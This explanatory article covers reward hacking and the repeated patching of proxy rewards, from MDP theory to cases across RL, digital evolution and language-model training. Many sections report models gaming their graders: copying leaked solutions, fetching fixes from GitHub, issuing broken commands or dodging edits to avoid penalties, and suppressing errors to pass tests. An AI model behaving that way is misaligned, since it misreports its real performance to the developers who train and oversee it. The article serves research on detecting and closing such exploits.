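# Patching reward functions exploit by exploit, and the formal limits on unhackable proxies

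## What are a proxy reward, an exploit and a patch?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and they now use it for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Designers write the reward function, or collect data from which to learn one, and it seldom matches the goal exactly. Where the two differ, training can produce behaviour that scores well without achieving the goal. Designers usually respond by changing the reward function, or another part of the training setup, so that the unwanted behaviour no longer scores well, and then they train again.

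### States, actions and return

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states, which are the situations the program can be in, and a set of actions the program can take. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each state. Together, these form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

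A discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 counts as 8 if it arrives now, 4 if it arrives in one step and 2 if it arrives in two.

A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. It is deterministic if it picks the same action every time it is in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choice of actions. Training is a search for policies with a higher return.

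The same terms apply to language models. In the simplest case, the state is the user's request, the action is the whole answer, and the problem ends after one step, so the return is the average score of the answers. A coding assistant takes many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing a program, and each step is an action.

### Return as a sum over visit counts

There is a second way to compute a return, and most of the theory of proxy rewards depends on it. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. A visit at the first step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. Then:

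Return = the sum, over all states s and actions a, of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The formula only regroups the terms by state and action, instead of adding up rewards in order of time. For each state and action, it adds up the discount weights for every time the policy took that action in that state, then multiplies the total by the reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses an environment small enough to work through by hand. It has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 always leads to state 1. The program starts in either state with probability one half, and γ is 0.5. In state 0, action 0 has reward 0 and action 1 has reward 3. In state 1, action 0 has reward 2 and action 1 has reward 1.

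Take the policy that switches state at every step. If it starts in state 0, it takes action 1 there at the first, third and fifth steps and so on, with weights 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which add up to 4/3. If it starts in state 1, it takes that same action at the second, fourth and sixth steps, with weights 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which add up to 2/3. The average is 1. By symmetry the visit count of action 0 in state 1 is also 1, and the return is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The other three deterministic policies work out the same way:

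| Policy | State 0, action 0 (reward 0) | State 0, action 1 (reward 3) | State 1, action 0 (reward 2) | State 1, action 1 (reward 1) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Every row of visit counts adds up to 2, because the discount weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2 for any policy. A policy can therefore only move visits from one place to another, without changing the total.

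The return is linear in the visit counts, so mixing two sets of visit counts mixes their returns in the same proportions. Suppose the program tosses a coin once at the start to decide whether to always switch or always take action 1. Its visit counts are halfway between the first two rows of the table, and its return is 4, halfway between 5 and 3. The return is not linear in the action probabilities. A program that takes action 1 in state 0 and tosses a coin every time it is in state 1 has a return of 4.2, because the repeated tosses change how often it is in each state, and therefore its visit counts.

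Many papers call the visit counts the occupancy measure. Some, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. The return then becomes an average reward per step (2.5 for the switching policy), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case of a reward function going wrong in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. But the game does not directly reward progress around the course, and players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and trained a program to maximise it. The program steered the boat into an isolated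 lagoon and drove in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was still about 20 percent above that of human players.

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, here a good finish in the race. The proxy reward is the one the program trains on, here the game's score. Circling in the lagoon is an exploit, meaning behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The points per target stayed the same, but the policy had high visit counts for three of the targets. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the targets in *Specification gaming* as a shaping reward, which is a reward given along the way to make a goal easier to learn. They point out that such rewards can change which policy is best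 unless they have a particular mathematical form.

Reward hacking is improvement on the proxy reward that comes with worse performance on the true reward. This informal definition is enough for most purposes, but it doesn't specify a baseline for "worse". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) raises two difficulties. Maximising a function unrelated to the goal also gives bad results, but it would be odd to call this reward hacking, since the function was never a reasonable proxy. It also seems wrong to say that a proxy has failed when the result is decent but not the best possible. One way to draw the line is to compare the trained policy with a reference policy, an existing policy that the designer trusts, and call it reward hacking if the trained policy has the lower true return. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter test, without a threshold, based on whether the proxy and the true reward rank any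 two policies in opposite orders.

### Why designers use proxies

Often nobody can write down the true reward, so designers use things they can measure instead. Clark and Amodei wrote that it is "often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what we want an agent ...".

A true reward can be easy to state but hard to learn from. A boat race has a clear result, but a boat that steers at random early in training may never finish, and then every attempt scores zero and the learning algorithm can't tell which attempts were better. Researchers call such a reward sparse. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe the usual remedy, a denser reward that also gives credit for intermediate progress, and test how well experts write one. They gave 30 reinforcement learning practitioners a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another.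 The goal was for the program to spend as many time steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The practitioners had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53 percent of them wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended.

Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to practitioners tending to rate how good each situation is relative to the others, when the algorithm adds those ratings up over time. A rating that looks harmless for a single step can therefore determine the total reward if the program is in that situation often enough. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much reward as the situations in which the program has eaten, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking.

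Language models are trained on substitutes for people's true preferences, mostly because those preferences are "expensive, noisy, and hard to observe" (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). One substitute is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It reduces many different, context-dependent judgements to a single number. Developers can also have another AI model judge the answers, but the proxy then inherits that model's blind spots. For mathematics and programming, they often use automatic checks such as unit tests, which are objective but narrow, because a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it.

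*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a proxy of this last type to train a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by its own. A correct program 1.2 times as fast as the reference therefore scored 1.5.

### Kinds of patch

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the common cycle in which the designer writes a proxy, trains a program on it, watches what the program does, and edits the reward by hand to remove the unwanted incentive. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent had used trial and error of this general sort for their most recent reward function.

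A patch is a change made to remove a known exploit, and it need not change the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues count both the training environment and the rewards as part of the task specification. Designers have patched both, as well as the components that connect them.

- A penalty term subtracts reward for a named behaviour. In the boat race, a designer could deduct points for driving the wrong way round the course.
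- A hard constraint cancels the reward of anything that breaks a stated rule. Baronio and colleagues found their model rewriting only the easy operations and leaving the ones worth optimising to PyTorch, a ready-made software library, so they gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, add a written rule after each successful exploit, and a strategy that breaks any rule on the list gets nothing.
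- A stricter grader or test measures the same thing more carefully. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, also rewarded speed on graphics processors, and found that 82 of 250 generated programs moved work onto parallel queues that the timer did not watch. They changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish.
- A changed data rule alters which attempts count in training. The software company Cursor used to discard attempts in which its coding model, Composer, issued an invalid command to a tool. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report, the model came to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt never brought a negative reward. The team began to count those attempts as failures.
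- A changed environment takes away the means. The AI company Poolside cleaned up the local copy of a software project after an earlier exploit, and its model then searched for the project and its reference solution on the code-sharing site GitHub. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an attempt to block the site, which proved harder than it sounds.

Li and colleagues also capped unusually large rewards so that no single high-scoring program could dominate training, whether or not its speed was genuine. A cap like this is a safeguard but not a patch in this sense, because it limits the effect of undiscovered exploits without removing them.

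### A patch as a correction term

Any change to the reward itself has a simple form. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction g:

True reward = proxy reward + g

This is always possible, since g is defined as the true reward minus the proxy, a difference that Wang and colleagues call the proxy gap. A patched reward is the proxy plus the designer's attempt at g. For a penalty, the attempt is a negative number on the penalised actions and zero everywhere else. For a hard constraint, it cancels the forbidden answer's old score. For example, a program that used forbidden operators and earned 1.5 under the scoring rule of Baronio and colleagues gets a correction of −1.5. For a stricter timer, it is the new speedup minus the old one. If a program is no faster than the reference, its speedup should be 1, so if the old timer put it at 18, the correction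 is −17.

Because the return is a sum of rewards times visit counts, a correction changes a policy's return by the correction times the visit count, added up over states and actions. Suppose the rewards in the two-state example are a proxy, and the designer regards constant switching as an exploit. A penalty of 3 on action 0 in state 1 lowers the return of the switching policy from 5 to 2, so "always action 1", still at 3, becomes the best of the four policies. A penalty smaller than 2 would have left switching with the highest return. The designer had no complaint about "always action 0", but the penalty of 3 also lowers its return, from 1 to −0.5, because that policy takes the penalised action whenever it starts in state 1.

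Changes to the environment do not fit this form, because they leave R unchanged and alter the transitions, and therefore which visit counts any policy can reach. Cursor's new data rule is somewhere between the two, because it gave a negative reward to broken commands, which previously had no reward at all.

Writing a patch as a correction does not make the right correction easier to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn the correction from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. A designer working by hand relies mainly on the exploit for information. The designer typically sets the correction for the states and actions where the exploit occurred and leaves it at zero elsewhere.

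## What happened when designers patched exploits one at a time?

Patching an exploit and training again sometimes solves the problem. When another exploit appears, the patch may or may not have caused it. The patch may have changed the scoring so that it rewards a behaviour that used to earn nothing. It may have been too narrow, so that a close variant of the old behaviour still scores highly. Or the new exploit may rely on a separate fault that was already in the setup but was discovered only after the old exploit stopped earning reward. A more careful patch can avoid creating an exploit, and a broader one can cover the variants, but neither fixes a separate fault. Published accounts do not always give enough detail to tell which of these happened, and some list several exploits from one project without giving their order.

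### Digital organisms and the speed test

Some of the most detailed accounts come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs with random changes and the more successful programs leave more copies. Selection replaces reinforcement learning as the training process, and the researcher's rule for which programs survive serves as the proxy reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from the field.

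In the Avida system, small self-copying programs called organisms compete for computing time. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to use it to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms could also gain by performing tasks that made their code run faster, and therefore copy itself faster. To keep such gains out of the experiment, Ofria had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system deleted it.

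Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria patched the test by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test, and if it did, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria then fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors.

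Randomising the inputs removed the cue that the organisms had relied on, but it left open a close variant of the exploit, in which an organism was slow during the test and fast afterwards by chance. The patch may even have made this variant possible. Lehman and colleagues do not say where the organisms got their randomness, but if it came from the inputs, it was not available in the test until Ofria randomised them. The last fix probably held because it stopped relying on a single test. Under the earlier rule, a mutant that was slow during the test was safe from then on.

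### Patches to fitness functions and simulators

In engineering uses of digital evolution, the researcher usually writes a fitness function, a score that determines which candidates reproduce. Peter Krcah used one to breed simulated creatures, built from blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

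Krcah therefore changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. In this case the patch did create the next exploit. Toppling lowered a tower's centre of gravity, so it gained little or nothing under the old measure, but it raised the one block that the new measure scored.

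William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms on the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, and the next search found more low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law. Lehman and colleagues describe this as another edge case in the simulator, so the fault had been in the model from the start, but the physicists had no reason to look for it until the search stopped putting atoms on the same point. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

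Other patches in the same collection worked. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to walk, scoring them by average speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He stopped this by giving each creature time to fall and settle before its movement counted. In another experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had presented the two in strict alternation, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem. During development of the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine to carry them straight up walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

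In each of these cases the researchers removed something the exploit needed: the stored energy of a tall body, the alternating order, the bug. Krcah instead left tall bodies possible and changed what he measured. The first kind of patch is not clearly more reliable, because Ofria also removed what the exploit needed when he randomised the inputs, and a variant survived.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so it cannot be used to estimate how often patches hold. Designers may never write up a patch that works at the first attempt, because it makes a dull story. The published record therefore over-represents striking failures, for language models as well as for simulated creatures. Estimating the rate requires controlled experiments in which researchers record every round of patching.

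### The Lego-stacking arm

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The true reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, which was too sparse for the arm to learn from.

The team at DeepMind added rewards for intermediate steps. With a reward of 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. With a further 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but made no progress beyond that. The arm learned the whole task only after the team added terms that varied smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its target position.

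While designing these terms, the team met several unexpected failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In a third, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The flipped brick is often retold on its own, but Popov and colleagues list the three failures together. They do not say which came first or whether fixing one led to another, so the case is evidence that hand-written intermediate rewards go wrong easily, not that patching one exploit creates others.

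The flipped brick came from a mistake in the code, which a correct reference point fixes. The refusal to stack has a different cause. In the published reward, a finished stack earns 1 and a held brick 0.25, so holding the brick forever is not the best policy. But a learning algorithm improves a policy by small changes, and it can get stuck on holding if every small change towards stacking loses reward at first.

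Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards. They started each practice attempt from a state along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm sometimes began with the brick nearly in place and could discover the stacking reward by chance. A reward of 1 for success was then sufficient alone, which left no grasping term to exploit. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

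### How practitioners revise rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving programs by reinforcement learning. Researchers from eight publications described how they arrived at their reward functions, and all eight used much the same method. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or changed the features until the program drove acceptably.

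Booth and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to write a reward for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. Each participant had about an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three times. They could have used the true reward unchanged, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent added something to it. On average they tried 4.1 reward functions. Half of them pointed out an error at least once before changing the reward. One realised that a heavy penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would also punish the program on its way back to the water.

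Revision did not reliably improve the result. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked at least when food and water were close together. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using standard versions of three learning algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), an abandoned reward function did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's abandoned function led to about 138,000 time steps without hunger over the course of training, and the final one to about 1,000. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the participant had fitted the reward to one algorithm and one group of settings, and the fit did not carry over to others.

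The study also shows that a fault can stay hidden through several rounds of revision if the designer happens to train on easy layouts. The positions of food and water changed each time a participant trained a new program. The right policy scored highest under 83 percent of the final reward functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. This works when the food is near the water, but when it is far away, the best policy is to stay at the water and collect the 0.5.

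These results come from hour-long sessions in one small grid world, and practitioners with weeks to spend might do better. But the task required setting only four numbers, and everyone knew the true reward.

Researchers now hand much of this trial and error to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from a team including researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems on simulated robots. In a typical system, a language model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best reward function, and has the language model revise it based on the results. The team found that extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. They think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

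Two members of the team then watched recordings of the trained policies. Of the 67 policies for walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward. In all nine, the robots flailed, and neither the walking nor the crawling looked right. The team also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Many of these systems use the benchmark's reward to decide which revision to keep, so if flailing earns a high reward, further rounds of revision don't select against it.

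### Cursor's Composer

Cursor trains Composer partly on the reactions of real users, and can release a new version every five hours. During this training, Composer learned to issue broken commands, and it continued until Cursor counted those attempts as failures instead of discarding them.

Jackson and colleagues describe a second exploit that was harder to patch. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to the user's code. Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor could not simply penalise questions because, unlike broken commands, they are often useful, and it wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous. But the reward never made asking less attractive than editing, however many questions Composer had already asked, and without a correction the share of responses with edits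 would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

In both exploits, Composer avoided a bad score by producing nothing that Cursor would score. Jackson and colleagues present them as separate examples and do not say that fixing the broken commands led to the questions. They report that both patches worked. They also argue that training on real users makes exploits easier to catch, because users who want to get something done complain when a model cheats, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. This is plausible for broken commands and missing edits, which users notice at once, but less plausible for faults that a user would discover only months later.

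### OpenAI's goblins

An exploit can also outlast the reward that produced it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells an account that OpenAI published in April 2026. Several versions of ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins remarkably often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model built to give the system a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar answers that did not, and the models trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on outputs from those models, and the habit spread.

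The goblins harmed nobody, but their spread shows a limit of patching. Once a model's outputs have been used to train its successors, repairing the reward model alone won't fix those successors. The designer also has to find and remove the affected data, or train the habit out of each model that has picked it up.

### A grader that needed three repairs

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the clearest recent sequence of patches in *Maco-RL*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on several kinds of task at once, including office work with email, calendars and documents. The model had to call software tools in an exact format. A larger language model helped grade the attempts, and any attempt scoring at least 0.70 received the full reward of 1.

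The grading was too lenient about invalid tool calls. At step 93 of training, one attempt received the full reward although the system had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. Training reinforced everything in such attempts, including the faulty calls, because they earned high rewards. Two steps later, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, and the rejections affected 94.3 percent of all turns. Hardly any tool worked, so the reward collapsed.

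Zhang and colleagues repaired the setup three times, going back to an earlier saved version of the model each time:

| Collapse | Restart from | Patch | Steps until the next collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each format error, but never go below 0 | 76 |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Halve the length limit and cut the maximum number of turns from 150 to 50 | 57 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the attempt with a reward of 0 at the first malformed call | None in 100 steps |

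They also changed the grading so that only successful tool calls counted towards completing a task.

The same weakness returned after each of the first two patches, so they had left the original problem unsolved rather than creating a new one. The deduction may have failed partly because an attempt that was going to score 0 anyway lost nothing through its errors, and even an attempt worth 1 had nothing more to lose after the tenth error. Cutting the number of turns limited how many errors could occur but did not increase the penalty for each one. The last patch removed the whole reward for a single malformed call.

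The final stretch of 100 steps without a collapse was longer than either earlier interval, which is some evidence that the problem was over. But each safeguard was added to the earlier ones, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the last one by itself. Giving a zero for the first mistake is also severe, and could discourage a model from using tools at all in tasks it can do without them, although they report no such effect.

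### Leaked solutions in coding tasks

In the same project, Zhang and colleagues found a different exploit in a set of programming tasks. The model had to add a feature to existing software, and it received a reward of 1 if all the tests passed. The designers created these tasks by removing the feature from software that already had it, but in many tasks they missed copies of the original code in build folders, installed packages and archives. The model found these copies and copied the code back.

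In one early run, the model copied leaked solutions in 12.33 percent of all attempts at these tasks and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more for training because the algorithm makes rewarded attempts more frequent. The team deleted the leaked copies and the parts of the version history that contained solutions, and protected the test files against tampering. They give no figure for copying after these changes, so it is unclear how well the changes worked.

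A model can reach a published solution in many ways, and blocking one leaves the others open. Poolside found this out when its model turned from the local project files to GitHub. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, lists five ways the company's model obtained published fixes for bugs it was supposed to repair. It installed a newer release of the software and read the code, downloaded the corrected file, copied the whole up-to-date project, looked up the discussion of the bug, or searched through version numbers for a release that might contain the fix.

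Xiaomi's team first removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches, cut off the version history at the point where the task began, and blocked network access to published fixes. Then, unlike the designers in the earlier cases, they had a separate AI agent search the cleaned environments for exploits before training, giving it examples of known ones. The agent found many exploits that the team had never seen in training and that the clean-up had missed. The team closed these and ran the agent again, repeating the cycle until it could find no working exploit in any environment.

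The routes the agent found in later rounds were most likely there from the start, since deleting files and blocking connections seldom opens a new way to a solution. Repeated patching can end in such a case, because each round closes some of a fixed set of routes. The agent eventually found no more routes, but this shows only that this particular agent could not find any. The team expected the model to discover more shortcuts as it improved, so they kept inspecting its attempts during training. A grading model also checked for copied solutions, and any attempt with a confirmed copy received a reward of 0.

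The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent throughout the final training runs. The early run of Zhang and colleagues had 12.33 percent, but the two teams used different tasks and counting methods. Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 attempts, so 2 percent would still be about 500 attempts per step. The figure also excludes any copying the grading model missed, and those attempts kept their reward.

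Removing leaked solutions does not fix gaps in the tests. When Xiaomi's team trained a model on test results alone, the model increasingly wrote code that suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks or changed settings to suit the evaluation. A search for leaks would not have found this behaviour, because none of it involved a leak. Models trained with an additional grader, which compared the passing solutions and favoured the better ones, tended to make smaller changes that kept to the task.

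## What do experiments with repeated patching measure?

In 2026 several research groups ran experiments in which one program attacks a reward function or grader, another patches it, and the attack begins again. Some of these experiments count the exploits found, while others measure how far an exploit outscores an honest answer, how often a fresh attack succeeds, or whether correct solutions still pass after the patch. The same patches can look useless on one measure and effective on another.

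### Counting loopholes as the rules accumulate

Liu and colleagues add a written rule after each successful exploit. They work with 72 simulated rule systems, which they call SocioHack. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation, removed the amendments that institutions had made to close loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. For the US rules on drug patents, the key includes a 2003 law that allows only one 30-month delay per application to sell a generic version. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

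The model in training, which has 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a strategy in plain English. A second language model turns the strategy into actions from a fixed set, works out their consequences and computes a score. A strategy that breaks a listed rule earns nothing. Any other strategy earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six strategies of that round. The second model also writes the new rules, and the first model receives the longer list of rules in the next round.

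The main measure is recall, the share of withheld amendments whose loophole at least one strategy exploited. After the standard ten rounds, the trained model's recall averaged 61 percent over the 32 real regulations. The same model without training reached 54 percent when it wrote 60 strategies in one batch, and 43 percent when it saw the list of rules grow. So the growing list seems to have narrowed the untrained model's search, and training more than made up for it. In the invented worlds, however, training did worse than the single batch, with recall of 52 percent against 61.

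Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real regulations:

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Rules on the list at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
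| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Three of the five runs reached their best score by round 12, and no run improved its best score after round 50. The total number of loopholes kept growing over the full 100 rounds, but the later ones were less profitable, and many differed little from earlier ones. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later strategies used the same mechanism as before, adapted to the wording of the new rules.

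The last column makes it less clear that the supply of loopholes is endless. In four systems no strategy passed in the final round, and with six strategies per round, 17 percent would mean that only one passed. The rules may have finally closed the loopholes, or a list of 40 or 50 prohibitions may have left little that any strategy could do, honest or not. The figures can't be used to tell which happened, because the loop has no step that checks whether an honest strategy still passes.

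All of these counts depend on how a language model interprets the strategies, since it both simulates their outcomes and decides whether each one matches an amendment. Human annotators agreed with its matching on 93 of 100 pairs and accepted its interpretation of the actions in about 90 percent of cases. But the model can match one broad strategy to many amendments. It matched a single paragraph of advice on cheap flights to nine of the ten airline amendments. The paragraph recommended booking tickets through to a city beyond the traveller's real destination, taking only carry-on luggage, and comparing fuel surcharges. Liu and colleagues list excess credit for broad strategies among the limits of their method.

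### Larger penalties and defences during training

The scoring schemes in SocioHack contain penalties. In the social-media system, for example, a strategy loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if it suspends the account. Liu and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and repeated the training on all 32 real regulations. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat. Even at 20 times the original penalties, the model found most of the known loopholes.

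One likely reason is that a penalty affects only strategies that incur it, so a loophole that leads to no removal or suspension is not penalized at any multiple. The ranking may also have weakened the effect of the change, because the strategy in last place gets the same reward however far behind it is.

The team also tried to suppress the loopholes by changing the training algorithm, on three regulations covering insider trading, international tax avoidance and bankruptcy. Average recall was 0.70 without a defence. Making the model's choice of words much less random lowered average recall the most, to 0.57, but also made its strategies less varied. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, a bonus for randomness and a periodic reset of the trained weights left recall between 0.63 and 0.73.

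These differences are small. Recall in each system is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests ten amendments per system, so the best defence prevented about four discoveries out of 30. Recall also didn't fall steadily as the penalty for drifting got stronger. It was 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.73 at the five strengths. Recall is a crude measure of a defence because it counts a loophole as found if one strategy exploited it once, so a defence could make the model use every loophole a tenth as often and leave recall unchanged.

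### How far an exploit outscores an honest answer

A different design compares each exploit with an honest attempt at the same task. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on open-ended expert tasks, mainly medical ones, with no answer key. A language model writes each task and its rubric, a list of criteria that earn or lose points. A judge, also a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points, minus a small deduction for excessive length.

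Before training on a task, the system tests its rubric. An adversary sees the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The system then computes:

Lead = score of the exploit − score of the honest answer

If the honest answer wins by more than 0.20, the rubric normally passes. Otherwise a repair step rewrites the task and the rubric up to twice, and the adversary attacks each rewrite with a new answer. The system adopts a rewrite only if the new exploit has a smaller lead than the old one. Every task then enters training, including those whose rubric the adversary can still beat.

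The system makes further repairs during training. It looks for tasks where a judge that cannot see the rubric does not rank the highest-scoring answer among the best. It then proposes new criteria and tests each one on that answer, the exploit, and on a better one. A criterion that earns points passes only if the better answer meets it and the exploit does not, and a criterion that deducts points passes only if the reverse is true.

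In one case the task was to write a teaching summary on collarbone injuries in adolescents. The exploit scored 1.00 and the better answer 0.47. The repair step proposed a criterion worth 6 points for naming a specific danger of the bone being pushed backwards. Only the better answer named one. The original rubric had 19 positive points, so the criterion reduced the exploit's lead of 0.53 by about 6/19, or 0.32.

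After the first patch in training, the adversary attacked the patched rubrics again and found a new exploit, using a different answer, in 247 of 293 cases (84 percent). On average, the patches were more than strong enough for the exploits they targeted. The average lead at discovery was 0.40, each new criterion reduced it by about 0.23, and the system accepted between two and three criteria per case.

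The repairs made before training look much better. Among the rewrites that the system adopted, the mean lead of a fresh exploit over an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The direction of this change means little, since the system rejected any rewrite that did not reduce the lead, but its size is informative. Even after the repairs, a deliberately useless answer scored about as well as an honest one on average, and the honest answer scored higher on only a third of these tasks.

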